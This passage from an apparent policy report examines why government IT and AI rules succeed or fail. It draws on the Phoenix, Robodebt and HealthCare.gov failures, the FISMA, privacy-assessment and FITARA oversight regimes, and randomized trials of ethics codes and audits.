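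The Phoenix inquiry therefore supports the auditing explanation, since nobody independent was checking, and the incentive explanation, since the executives were trying to meet a budget and a date. It also complicates the theory that Pressman and Wildavsky drew from Oakland, which counted every approval as a point where a program could fail. The 101 Canadian departments that depended on Phoenix had no power to approve or reject the launch, and a veto for even a few of them might have stopped it. An independent reviewer of an AI impact assessment is useful because they can withhold approval, and that same power slows the project.

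Michael Ferguson, then Canada's Auditor General, thought the audit had established how Phoenix failed but not why. In the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (2018), he attributed the failure to an "obedient public service" that fears mistakes and follows procedures to avoid blame. He wrote that deputy ministers served too briefly to understand their departments, with three holding the post during the project, and that each public failure led to more rules, until nobody could comply with them all. This is close to Pahlka's view of rigid procedure. However, it is Ferguson's own judgment, not an audit finding, and a government-wide culture can't by itself explain why this project failed when others did not.

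Ferguson also predicted that a standard list of lessons would not prevent another such failure. One lesson of Phoenix was to simplify the government's more than 80,000 pay rules before buying another system. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2026) found that progress on this had been slow, so the department was adapting the replacement, Dayforce, to the old rules. *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada* gives the cost of adapting it as almost $4 million a year. Global News reported that the government expects the replacement to cost more than $4.2 billion, a figure that Hogan called rough and probably too low. Unlike paying to work around the rules, simplifying them requires the government and many unions to agree.

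### How averaging creates a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended, but its method of calculating debts was flawed. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while employers usually report pay to the tax office as a total for a longer period. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, used computers to compare the tax office's records with its own. If they didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for pay received years earlier. If the person didn't provide payslips or other proof, the department spread the employer's total evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

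Suppose, with simplified rules and invented amounts, that a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit of $550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

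| In each fortnight on benefit | Her real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Debt | $0 | $450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The department would demand $5,850 from someone who owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only when income is steady, and people who move on and off benefits seldom have steady incomes.

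Averaging can also overstate what a person is owed. Someone who stays on benefit all year and earns $600 every second fortnight should receive $550 and $300 in alternating fortnights, or $11,050 over the year. Averaging treats this as $300 of income every fortnight and gives a benefit of $11,700, so the government would appear to owe the person $650. An agency that searches only for overpayments will miss this kind of error while acting on the first.

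Staff had used averaging before 2015, but an officer would normally look for better evidence first, for example by asking the employer. Removing most of this work let the department go from investigating about 20,000 mismatches a year to starting that many investigations in a week at the scheme's peak. In 2021 an Australian judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$750 million of it.

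### Legal advice that officials did not act on

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to testify, found in its July 2023 report that officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began.

| Date | What people in government learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention that the law would need to change |
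| From early 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The government did not appeal, and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm reached the same view in draft advice | Social Services did not ask for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that the debts were unlawful | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

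The government did not appeal, and so avoided a court ruling that would have applied to everyone. Recipients who challenged their debts could win their own cases, while others in the same position continued to pay.

Ministers and the heads of both departments could have stopped the scheme at any stage. At the start, this would have meant asking Parliament to change the law or giving up more than a billion dollars in savings promised in the budget. The commission concluded that the top official at Human Services knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent, knowing that the minister wanted the scheme and that the savings depended on averaging. Admitting the truth then became more expensive every month, because each new debt added to the amount the government would have to refund.

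Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports the incentive explanation. Capacity explains little, because the lawyers did find the problem. Decentralization made matters worse, since one department knew the law while another ran the scheme, and each could assume that the other had settled the legal question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an outside body that investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, but the commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. The Ombudsman's report did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

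### Drafts and interim approvals

Each government had a safeguard that could have stopped the system, but in each case a provisional document took the place of a final one. HealthCare.gov needed a signed authorization to operate. On September 24, 2013, a week before the launch, the CMS security chief warned that staff had not finished the security tests. Three days later the administrator signed a six-month interim authorization on condition that the tests continued. In Canada, a preliminary privacy assessment of Phoenix in 2012 found four high and six moderate risks. The department never completed the final one, and the system later exposed employees' personal information. In Australia, Social Services left the law firm's advice on Robodebt as a draft.

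Interim approval can be reasonable. CMS completed more security tests in December 2013, and its chief information officer signed a full one-year authorization the following March. The CMS approval had an expiry date, after which the site would have been operating without permission unless somebody acted. The Canadian assessment and the Australian draft could remain unfinished indefinitely. OMB's waivers for high-impact AI are closer to the CMS example, because the chief AI officer must recertify them every year.

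### Overruns across thousands of projects

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), by the Oxford researchers Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, examined how common such failures are by comparing budgets with results for 1,471 IT projects, about 92 percent of them in public agencies. The average project cost 27 percent more than planned. But one in six was an extreme case, and these projects on average cost 200 percent more and took almost 70 percent longer than planned.

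The extreme cases account for the whole average overrun. The one project in six with a 200 percent overrun adds 33 points to the average, more than the total of 27, so the other five must have come in about 8 percent under budget on average. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), a later book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives higher figures with the same pattern.

| Source | Average overrun | Share of extreme cases | Average overrun of extreme cases | Implied average for the rest |
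|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011 | 27% | 17% | 200% | 8% under budget |
| Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023 | 73% | 18% | 447% | 9% under budget |

The two sources define an extreme case differently, so the rise from 27 to 73 percent doesn't prove that projects got worse. In a 2022 study of 5,392 projects, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found that overruns follow a power law, in which very large overruns are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. A few more of these in a sample can make the average jump. They suggest the cause may be that parts of an IT system depend on one another, so one fault spreads to the rest. That fits HealthCare.gov, where a bottleneck at the account page stopped programmers from reaching the faults behind it.

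Managers who rely on their own experience can easily underestimate the risk of an extreme cost overrun. Even if each project has a one in six chance of one, an official may well see five in a row finish near their budgets. An agency that starts four such projects has about a 52 percent chance of at least one extreme overrun.

Cost figures also miss some failures. Phoenix and the move to the pay center had a budget of $310 million and cost $310 million, so a researcher who compared the two in 2016 would have recorded a success, but the executives had kept to the budget by removing functions. Robodebt would not appear as a failure either, because the system worked but did something unlawful. Compliance rates for AI safeguards can miss failures in the same way.

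The problem continues in the United States. GAO put the government's management of IT on its high-risk list in 2015 and kept it there in the 2025 edition, the most recent. The government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, most of it on running existing systems. In August 2026 an audit of the overhaul of VA's benefits system found gaps in planning, cost estimates and oversight that could delay it further (Graham, 2026, *VA’s benefits system overhaul is running into some familiar problems*). GAO had also criticized planning and oversight at HealthCare.gov 12 years earlier.

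### Failures without a comparison group

Governments hold inquiries only into projects that go badly, which makes warning signs look more predictive than they were. Suppose 20 of 100 projects fail, and all 20 had received serious warnings, as had 40 of the 80 that succeeded. Inquiries into the failures would find ignored warnings every time. Yet two-thirds of the warned projects would have succeeded, and a manager who stopped every warned project would cancel 40 good ones to avoid 20 bad ones.

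The officials at CMS had some reason to discount warnings. Medicare's drug program had launched with problems in 2006 and recovered, and several staff later described trouble before a deadline as normal for a large project. Bad news had become so frequent that it no longer alarmed them. Learning which warnings justify stopping a project would require comparing these projects with similar ones that went ahead despite warnings and worked. Cancelling the only full trial of a system, as the Phoenix executives did, is probably a better sign that a project should stop than a critical report is, because managers have less excuse for misjudging it.

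Hindsight also affects the testimony. People who are asked years later why a project failed already know the outcome, and some have reputations to protect. Emails written at the time are better evidence, and the investigators of HealthCare.gov and Phoenix read many. Several CMS staff thought the task would have been hard for anyone, given a fixed deadline and a new kind of system. The inspector general partly agreed, describing a high risk of failure from the start.

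The three cases also differ in how closely they resemble AI governance. HealthCare.gov and Phoenix were mainly construction projects, with a launch date on which a responsible person could refuse to proceed. A government-wide AI principle covers many systems already in use, most of which have no such date. People who build a website also usually find out quickly if it doesn't work. HealthCare.gov failed publicly within hours, and the payroll department took four months to recognize the problems with Phoenix. Robodebt lasted for years, despite loud complaints from recipients by early 2017, because each recipient had to disprove a debt individually and the department treated silence as agreement.

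An AI model that flags people for investigation is more like Robodebt in this respect. The 400 honest firms that the loan office delays each month don't know about one another, and none of them can see that the model is usually wrong. Under Robodebt, a fall in the share of debts upheld on appeal could have been a warning, if anyone with the power to stop the scheme had been required to check that figure.

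## What happened to earlier government-wide rules on IT, security and privacy

Congress gave agencies rules about technology long before anyone wrote AI principles. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, the E-Government Act of 2002 and the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) of 2014 each imposed a common set of duties on many agencies. Auditors could therefore compare agencies that followed a rule with those that didn't, which isn't possible in an inquiry into one failed project. The three laws have also had 12 to 30 years to produce results.

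### Chief information officers without authority

The Clinger-Cohen Act made the chief information officer (CIO) the focal point for managing IT in each agency, according to GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2011). Enforcement came mainly from GAO reviews and from lawmakers, who have pressed the issue since 1996, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2018). This enforcement achieved little at first. In 2011, when the government spent $79 billion on IT, GAO found that CIOs did not always have the responsibilities the act gave them. *GAO: CIOs 'limited' in budget, hiring abilities* (Lee, 2011) reported that they had limited control over money and staff.

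Seven years later, GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2018) compared the written policies of 24 agencies with six areas of responsibility that laws and guidance assign to a CIO. No agency's policies covered the whole role, and most agencies fell short in each of the six areas. Officials at most agencies told GAO that their CIOs did the work anyway, which would be practice without policy, nearly the reverse of decoupling. But the 24 CIOs admitted that they were not always very effective. GAO partly blamed OMB, whose guidance left out some of a CIO's responsibilities.

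When GAO asked CIOs what helped them, they often named clear guidance, legal authority and their place in the hierarchy. One attributed much of the agency's success in managing IT to good relations with its head and deputy head. Officials explaining their own difficulties may well exaggerate their lack of power, but Congress accepted the explanation and tried to strengthen the role through FITARA. By September 2024, CIOs reported to the head or deputy head at 17 of the 24 agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Scorecard 18* (2024). At the other seven, which included the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security, CIOs could report to them on only some IT decisions. Many chief AI officers are also CIOs, so they start with the same limits.

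### Security law and its paperwork

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), part of the E-Government Act of 2002, required each agency to appoint a chief information security officer and run a security program. Agencies had to assess risks, test and monitor their systems, and prepare for incidents. Inspectors general evaluated the programs, agencies filed reports, and Congress issued yearly grades.

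Critics argued that this enforcement rewarded the wrong work. The Washington think tank ITIF objected that evaluators checked whether an agency had a particular control, not whether it worked, so an intrusion alarm that nobody watched would still count. Three former OMB officials wrote that agencies spent tens of millions of dollars on reports and certifications that did little for security, as Federal News Radio reported. GAO also found that agencies had yet to fully or effectively carry out key elements of the program, as quoted in Route Fifty's *FISMA* (2010).

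Jackson (2009), in *How about a little love for FISMA?*, defended the law, pointing out that people had come to take security officers, testing and incident response for granted because FISMA had required them. Agencies had also moved much of their work online while attackers grew more capable, so security could have improved even if the number of break-ins stayed the same. Nobody could observe how agencies would have fared without the law. In 2013 and 2014, most agencies had written policies for managing risk and training staff, but GAO rated the implementation as mixed.

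Congress revised the law in December 2014 with the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act*. Reformers wanted continuous monitoring and better metrics, while others thought periodic reports were necessary for oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act included parts of both approaches. It let the Department of Homeland Security install security technology on other agencies' networks at their request, simplified the existing reports, and required agencies to tell Congress about major incidents as they occurred. Auditors now also judge how well a program works. In 2024, the inspector general's office at the General Services Administration tested the agency's systems and rated its program effective because most measures reached the top two levels of a maturity scale.

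Few agencies score that well. The September 2024 scorecard gives the inspectors general's ratings of 23 agencies as a percentage of the fourth maturity level, and only three reached 100 percent. It also gives each agency's result on a government-wide cybersecurity progress report. The average was about 90 percent on the progress report and 78 percent in the inspectors general's ratings, and 18 of the 23 agencies did better on the progress report. The State Department got 96 percent on the progress report and 60 percent from its inspector general. The two measure different things, but the size of the difference shows how much a security grade depends on who assesses it.

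Agencies still needed staff to carry out the law after the 2014 revision. *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* (Bracken, October 2026) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had not consistently carried out the law's measures. The bureau's CIO replied that the auditors had left out context and "significant improvements".

### One privacy duty, two departments

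The E-Government Act also requires an agency to complete a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people. The agency's CIO, or an equivalent official, reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes it where practicable. OMB instructs agencies to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and explain the final design in the assessment. OMB's impact assessment for high-impact AI is similar.

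Enforcement was weak. Agencies submitted their assessments to OMB with their budget requests, but OMB had assigned privacy to a policy analyst with little authority to challenge them. By 2008 nobody had contested an assessment in court. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) examines why practice differed so much under the same rule. It compares two programs that planned to put radio tags, chips that a reader can scan from a distance, into travel documents.

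| | State Department: electronic passport | Homeland Security: US-VISIT border program |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the chip | The passport's personal data and photo | A number linked to a separate database |
| Published assessment | A page and a half | Eight pages, then 33 |
| Treatment of risks | Named none, and did not mention radio tags | Listed threats and countermeasures |
| Official responsible for privacy | An assistant secretary with many other duties | A dedicated privacy officer who reported to the secretary |
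| Outcome | Extra safeguards after public criticism, and a year's delay | Department dropped the tags in 2007 |

State Department staff had discussed "skimming", in which a stranger secretly reads a passport's chip, as early as January 2003. The department did not request tests for it until February 2005, months after completing the assessment. At first it also rejected encryption, reasoning that the chip held only what anyone could read on the passport's data page. But a hidden chip reader could pick out Americans in a crowd without anyone seeing that page. Under pressure, the department added encryption, a locking code and a cover that blocks skimming.

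Bamberger and Mulligan give three reasons for the difference. The most visible is the standing of the privacy office. When Congress set up Homeland Security in 2002, it created a privacy officer's post there, the first in federal law. The first holder, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, was on the secretary's senior team and maintained that neither the secretary nor OMB should edit her reports. At the State Department, the post of assistant secretary was vacant for more than a year after May 2005.

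Expertise also mattered. Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who had managed privacy in companies, and placed some of them in the units that ran the programs. In other agencies, privacy offices had mostly grown out of teams that processed requests for records. These teams can complete a form but may not recognize that the distance from which a chip can be read is a policy decision.

The third reason is outside pressure, some of which Kelly invited. She met privacy and immigration groups, whose objections affected the later assessments and the design, and she helped create a committee of outside experts. Other pressure already existed. In December 2003, Senator Joseph Lieberman, who wrote the E-Government Act, publicly accused the department of using new border technology without the required assessment.

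The comparison has several weaknesses. Part of the evidence about Kelly's office comes from an interview with Kelly. The two Homeland Security assessments date from 2004, before the department gave formal notice of the radio tags in July 2005, so they are better evidence of how it assessed the whole border program than of how it assessed the tags. Finally, Homeland Security gave up the tags mainly because they could not show that the visitor leaving was the one who had entered, although Bamberger and Mulligan believe the privacy review encouraged scrutiny of the tags.

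Homeland Security's wider record was also poor. In 2006 it had no complete and current assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one. The State Department reported assessments for 151 percent of its covered systems because of a difference in terminology, so a ranking by completed forms would have placed it far above Homeland Security.

Outside pressure improved the passport but did little to change the State Department's habits. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2008) told a Senate committee that most of the department's privacy assessments were still one or two pages long, compared with 25 to 35 pages at Homeland Security. State Department officials had learned something, though, and Route Fifty's *State to DHS* (2006) reported that they were warning Homeland Security against long-range radio tags in a new border card. Homeland Security was determined to use the tags,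 even after one of its own committees condemned the idea in a report issued through its privacy office. That office was strong enough to produce a candid assessment but couldn't make the department act on it.

### Congress hands out grades

FITARA requires CIOs of the 24 largest agencies to rate the risk of major IT investments and certify that software projects deliver working parts in small steps. Agencies must also look for savings in their IT spending and close surplus data centers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Current State of Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform and Management* (2018), the law built on existing programs. Its enforcement was new. In November 2015, House subcommittees began giving each agency a letter grade, usually twice a year, using data that GAO helped compile. By about the 15th hearing, a House member doubted that Congress had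 ever held so many hearings on a single law.

| Scorecard | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd, December 2016 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 10th, mid-2020 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 18th, September 2024 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 2016 figures come from i360Gov and the 2020 figures from HSToday's *CIO Reporting, Working Capital Funds Remain Outliers in Agency IT Modernization Progress*. The rise was uneven because the subcommittee kept changing the grading criteria. In 2022 only one agency earned an A, and GovCIO Media's *Cyber Data Gaps Lower FITARA Scores* attributed the drop to new measures and missing security data.

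Some of the improvement was real. Three of the 24 agencies had a complete and current inventory of their software licenses when the scorecard first covered them, and all 24 did by December 2020, according to GAO's testimony to Congress in *Information Technology and Cybersecurity* (Harris, 2022). Fifteen agencies failed on data centers in 2015, and all 24 earned an A in December 2021. Between 2016 and 2022, agencies closed several thousand data centers and saved about $5 billion. Some of these closures would probably have happened anyway, because companies were also moving to cloud services.

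The total savings are harder to credit to FITARA. GAO officials and lawmakers cite $31.4 billion, which matches the sum of the agencies' figures on the 2024 scorecard. But those figures start in 2012, at least two years before Congress passed the law. They also include "cost avoidance", money that agencies believe they would otherwise have spent, according to Federal News Network's *‘Historic’ FITARA scorecard shows record 13 agencies earned A’s*. The law therefore probably saved no more than $31.4 billion, which is about 3 percent of federal IT spending over the period.

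The grades did less to fix the problems that led to the law. Federal IT management was still on GAO's high-risk list in July 2026 (GAO, *Technology Modernization Fund*, 2026).

### Working to the grade

The latest scorecard is still the 18th, of September 2024. Its six categories show what agencies could earn an A for.

| Category | Basis of the grade | A | B or C | D or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
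| Risk ratings | Share of major investments with a recent rating by the CIO | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Incremental development | Share of software projects certified as using it | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Phone and network contracts | Share of services moved off expired contracts | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Modernization fund | Whether the agency has a fund for reinvesting savings | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Security | Inspector general's rating and progress report, averaged | 8 | 15 | 0 |
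| Cloud computing | Share of procurement requirements met, as GAO judges it | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Agencies did best in the two categories that depend on their own CIOs' entries in a public database, the IT Dashboard. The overall grade is a plain average of the categories. Without those two, the results change from 13 A's, 10 B's and one C to nine A's, eight B's and seven C's. The Small Business Administration, for example, falls from a B to a C. This doesn't prove that any entry was false, but it shows how much the grades depend on what agencies reported about themselves.

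GAO later assessed 53 investments and compared its results with the CIOs' ratings from April 2025. It agreed with 27 of the ratings and found more risk in 24 investments, according to Bracken (2026), *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*. GAO blamed slow updates and lengthy rating processes, and the Commerce and Defense departments disagreed with its recommendations. An agency earned its A for rating its investments, whether or not the ratings were accurate. On the 2024 scorecard, NASA had rated all 11 of its major investments below medium risk and received an A in the category.

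Agencies paid attention to the test. The CIO's office at the US Agency for International Development worked with GAO to learn the exact intent of each metric and then prioritized the gaps, according to Federal News Network's *CIO reporting, working capital funds remain outliers in agency IT modernization progress*. In September 2024, MeriTalk counted seven agencies that had risen by two or three letter grades since February. A federal department can hardly transform its IT in seven months, but it can finish overdue documents, as one would expect from Power's audit trail. Still, working to the grade does no harm where the grade rewards what the rule was meant to achieve, as it did with closing data centers.

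FITARA also gave OMB duties, such as reviewing high-risk investments, but nobody graded OMB. MeriTalk reported that GAO had found 17 investments that OMB should have reviewed over three years. OMB had reviewed nine to some degree, and none of those reviews fully met the law's requirements. According to MeriTalk, by 2026 OMB had also stopped its yearly reviews of agencies' IT portfolios, citing a lack of resources. OMB may have been short of staff, but so were many of the agencies that improved their grades.

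### When a mandate changed practice

| Duty | What outsiders could check | Who pressed for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List software licenses | The inventory | Congress, with grades | From three agencies to all 24 by 2020 |
| Rate the risk of IT investments | Whether a rating existed | Congress, with grades | 23 A's, but 24 of 53 sampled ratings too low |
| Let CIOs report to the agency head | The organization chart | Congress, at first with grades | 17 of 24 agencies |
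| Review high-risk investments (OMB) | The review | GAO, without grades | No review fully met the law |
| Assess privacy risks | The published assessment | Advocates and, at Homeland Security, a senior insider | Thorough in some programs, token in others |

Visible pressure from Congress worked best when agencies had to produce something an outsider could verify. Agencies then had a reason to do the work and few ways to fake it. This fits the incentive explanation. Capacity can't explain the change in software inventories, because all 24 agencies produced one once they expected to be graded on it.

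The pressure also had to last. Gerry Connolly, the Virginia congressman who wrote FITARA, kept pushing for it for a decade, much as Lanterman did for his mental health reform. When the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee dropped the scorecard in 2023, Connolly issued it himself until September 2024. He has since died, and according to MeriTalk no scorecard had followed by December 2025. Even under Connolly, attention shifted. The committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018) lowered an agency's overall grade if its CIO did not report to the right official, but by 2024 the scorecard tracked this without counting it toward the grade.

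Public grades did not work as well for duties that call for judgment, such as rating a project's risk. The quality of that work depended on people inside the agency who knew the subject and had enough standing to deliver bad news, as Kelly did. Monitoring an AI model also calls for judgment. Lawmakers could quickly get more agencies to complete their AI inventories by grading them, but grading monitoring reports would probably produce reports without ensuring that they are accurate. A better check would be to have auditors redo a sample of the monitoring, as GAO did with the 53 investments, and to grade agencies on how closely their results match the auditors' results.

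### Whether it is too early to judge

Defenders of the AI rules can argue that agencies always adopt such mandates slowly, and the record gives them some support. Two years after FITARA, one agency had a failing grade and five had D's, but judging the law in 2016 would have been too harsh. GAO reported in 2022 that agencies had fully carried out about 77 percent of the roughly 5,300 IT and cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010. Agencies had fully carried out only about 11 percent of its 35 AI recommendations from December 2023 after 19 months. The two rates are hardly comparable, because agencies had years longer to act on most of the older recommendations.

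The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, on which Congress roughly modeled the privacy assessment, is the best precedent for giving such rules time to work. It requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. Many agencies resisted, and in 1973 the law professor Joseph Sax expected it to yield "little except fodder for law review writers" and work for consultants. Many people inside and outside government later considered it a success, although critics still dispute its value.

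But time alone did not change the agencies. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the drafters assumed that agencies would carry out the requirement on their own and gave nobody the job of overseeing it. A year later, an executive order strengthened a White House council, which issued three increasingly detailed sets of guidelines. Courts halted projects that lacked a proper study, which cost agencies time and money. Agency employees credited this oversight for the change. The Clinger-Cohen Act had no comparable enforcement, and 22 years after it passed, no agency's policies fully covered the CIO's role.

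The age of the AI rules therefore matters less than who checks compliance with them. It would be unfair to judge OMB's minimum practices by their first year, since they took full effect only in April 2026, but the inventories were due in March 2022, which is long enough ago to judge them. Agencies took six years to put their data centers in order, and they have less time with AI. The IRS went from 10 AI uses to 126 in less than three years, so a safeguard that arrives after six years will miss many of the systems it was meant for.

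Outside checks on federal technology have weakened. In April 2026, the federal CIO announced the end of the IT Dashboard, which supplied much of the data for the scorecard, calling it costly and inefficient. Bracken (2026) reports in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* that in September GAO finished an 18-month audit of how the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had handled data. Four agencies gave GAO incomplete information, and two, the Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs, did not engage with it at all.

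This could change soon. Wakeman (2026), in *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot*, reported in November that James Walkinshaw, formerly Connolly's chief of staff and now a congressman, wants the incoming House majority to bring back the scorecards. He had earlier proposed adding a stronger category for AI. If the House does so, the 2025 and 2026 inventories will provide a baseline. If agencies then improve quickly on what the scorecard covers but change little elsewhere, that would suggest they had lacked the incentive to comply more than the ability.

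## Experiments on ethics codes, audits, incentives and autonomy

Congress graded all 24 of the largest agencies on their IT, so nobody can tell how much they would have improved without grades. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people or offices to groups at random, changing something for one group and comparing the results. A difference too large to be chance must then come from the change. The four trials described here concern software developers' answers to a questionnaire, village roads, factory pollution and office supplies. None tested a rule on AI inside a government agency, so they apply to AI principles only by analogy.

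### Showing developers an ethics code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, intends its code of ethics to guide ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios about matters such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that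 they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, developers could copy work data to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. About 84 percent of professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code, so it had little room to help. It had more room in a scenario resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated on emissions tests. But 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43 percent) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38 percent).

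The groups were small. By a rough calculation, comparing 49 professionals with 56 would reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more, so the code could have changed the answer of one developer in ten without the researchers noticing. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the study compares a detailed code with a one-sentence principle and can't show how either compares with saying nothing. McNamara and colleagues also review earlier experiments with other codes. Several found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code, and others found no significant effect.

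Knowing about a real case seemed to matter more than the ethics code. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. But students weren't assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. Recognizing the story also shows a student which answer the researchers would consider wrong.

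### What written scenarios leave out

A questionnaire measures what people say they would do. It also presents them with an explicit choice, which a developer on the fraud model may never notice while trying to finish a release by Friday. The scenarios involve no deadline, manager or promotion, so they can't test whether a code still affects behavior under the incentives in the two-task model. People may also describe themselves as more ethical than they are, which would leave less room for a code to change their answers.

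A code may also help in ways that a questionnaire doesn't measure. It can give an employee grounds to refuse an order, or a company grounds to dismiss someone who ignores it. At Volkswagen, engineers raised objections to the software with managers but did not go to the authorities. They apparently knew it was wrong, so a code that only repeated this would have added little. McNamara and colleagues used written scenarios partly because software engineering researchers interviewed in a pilot seemed uncomfortable discussing their own dilemmas.

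Developers now also write ethical instructions for AI coding agents. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines the files that tell these agents how to behave, and classifies the ethical statements in them using Australia's AI principles. The statements focus more on developers than on users and the public. This kind of study has not yet shown whether the instructions work, but *Ethics by Configuration* suggests building tests to find out. Such a test could avoid two weaknesses of the ACM study, because researchers can run the same agent thousands of times with and without an instruction and record what it does.

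### Auditing village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a trial in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel under a national program funded by a World Bank loan, at an average cost of about $8,900 per project. The government's audit agency normally examined about 4 percent of projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned before building began that their project would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read the results aloud at a public meeting.

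To measure theft without relying on the villages' accounts or the auditors, Olken had engineers dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village reported spending. Because some sand and gravel disappears on any building site, he also had four short test roads built to measure losses without theft.

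In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time. When Olken included the culverts and walls built along with the roads, the reduction was slightly larger and less likely to be due to chance. In one analysis, the reduction for the roads alone was only 4.8 points and not statistically significant. The audits probably reduced the missing spending, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

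The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits. The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first visit.

Nearly a fifth of the money was missing even where an audit was certain. The auditors found some fault in 90 percent of the villages, but mostly in procedure. Half of the villages had not kept their daily expenditure ledger properly, and 17 percent had too few receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious but isn't enough to convict anyone of theft. Prosecutions were rare, so village officials mainly risked public embarrassment, having to return the money and losing votes. Where the village head faced reelection within two years, Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6 percent. As in the self-classification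 example, even a certain check doesn't deter an official if the penalty is small enough.

Among audited villages, those with better scores for administrative paperwork also had less money missing, which is somewhat more encouraging than Power's account of audits that examine only records. The auditors' scores for construction quality did not predict missing money. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports in *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt, so even an imperfect auditor can apparently do some good.

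Officials also replaced some of the stealing with jobs for relatives. Relatives of the person running the project were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones, a large increase given that about 30 percent of all households had such work. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs. Olken notes that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to build a good road, but he found some evidence that the jobs were rewards.

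### Villagers as monitors

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. In about two thirds of the villages, chosen in a separate lottery, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. Half of these villages also received anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but missing spending fell by only two or three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

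In villages that received only the invitations, missing spending on wages fell by 14 to 22 points, depending on the analysis, while missing spending on materials did not fall. Workers came to meetings to make sure they were paid. A thicker layer of gravel benefits everyone who uses the road, so each villager could leave it to others to argue for one. The comment forms reduced missing money only when schools handed them out, because village officials could otherwise give them to their supporters.

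In a later reanalysis, *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) found that the invitations and forms did substantially reduce missing spending in villages without an audit, but not in villages with one. They argue that people take less part in monitoring when they can rely on a credible auditor. If they are right, the two kinds of checking are more substitutes than complements.

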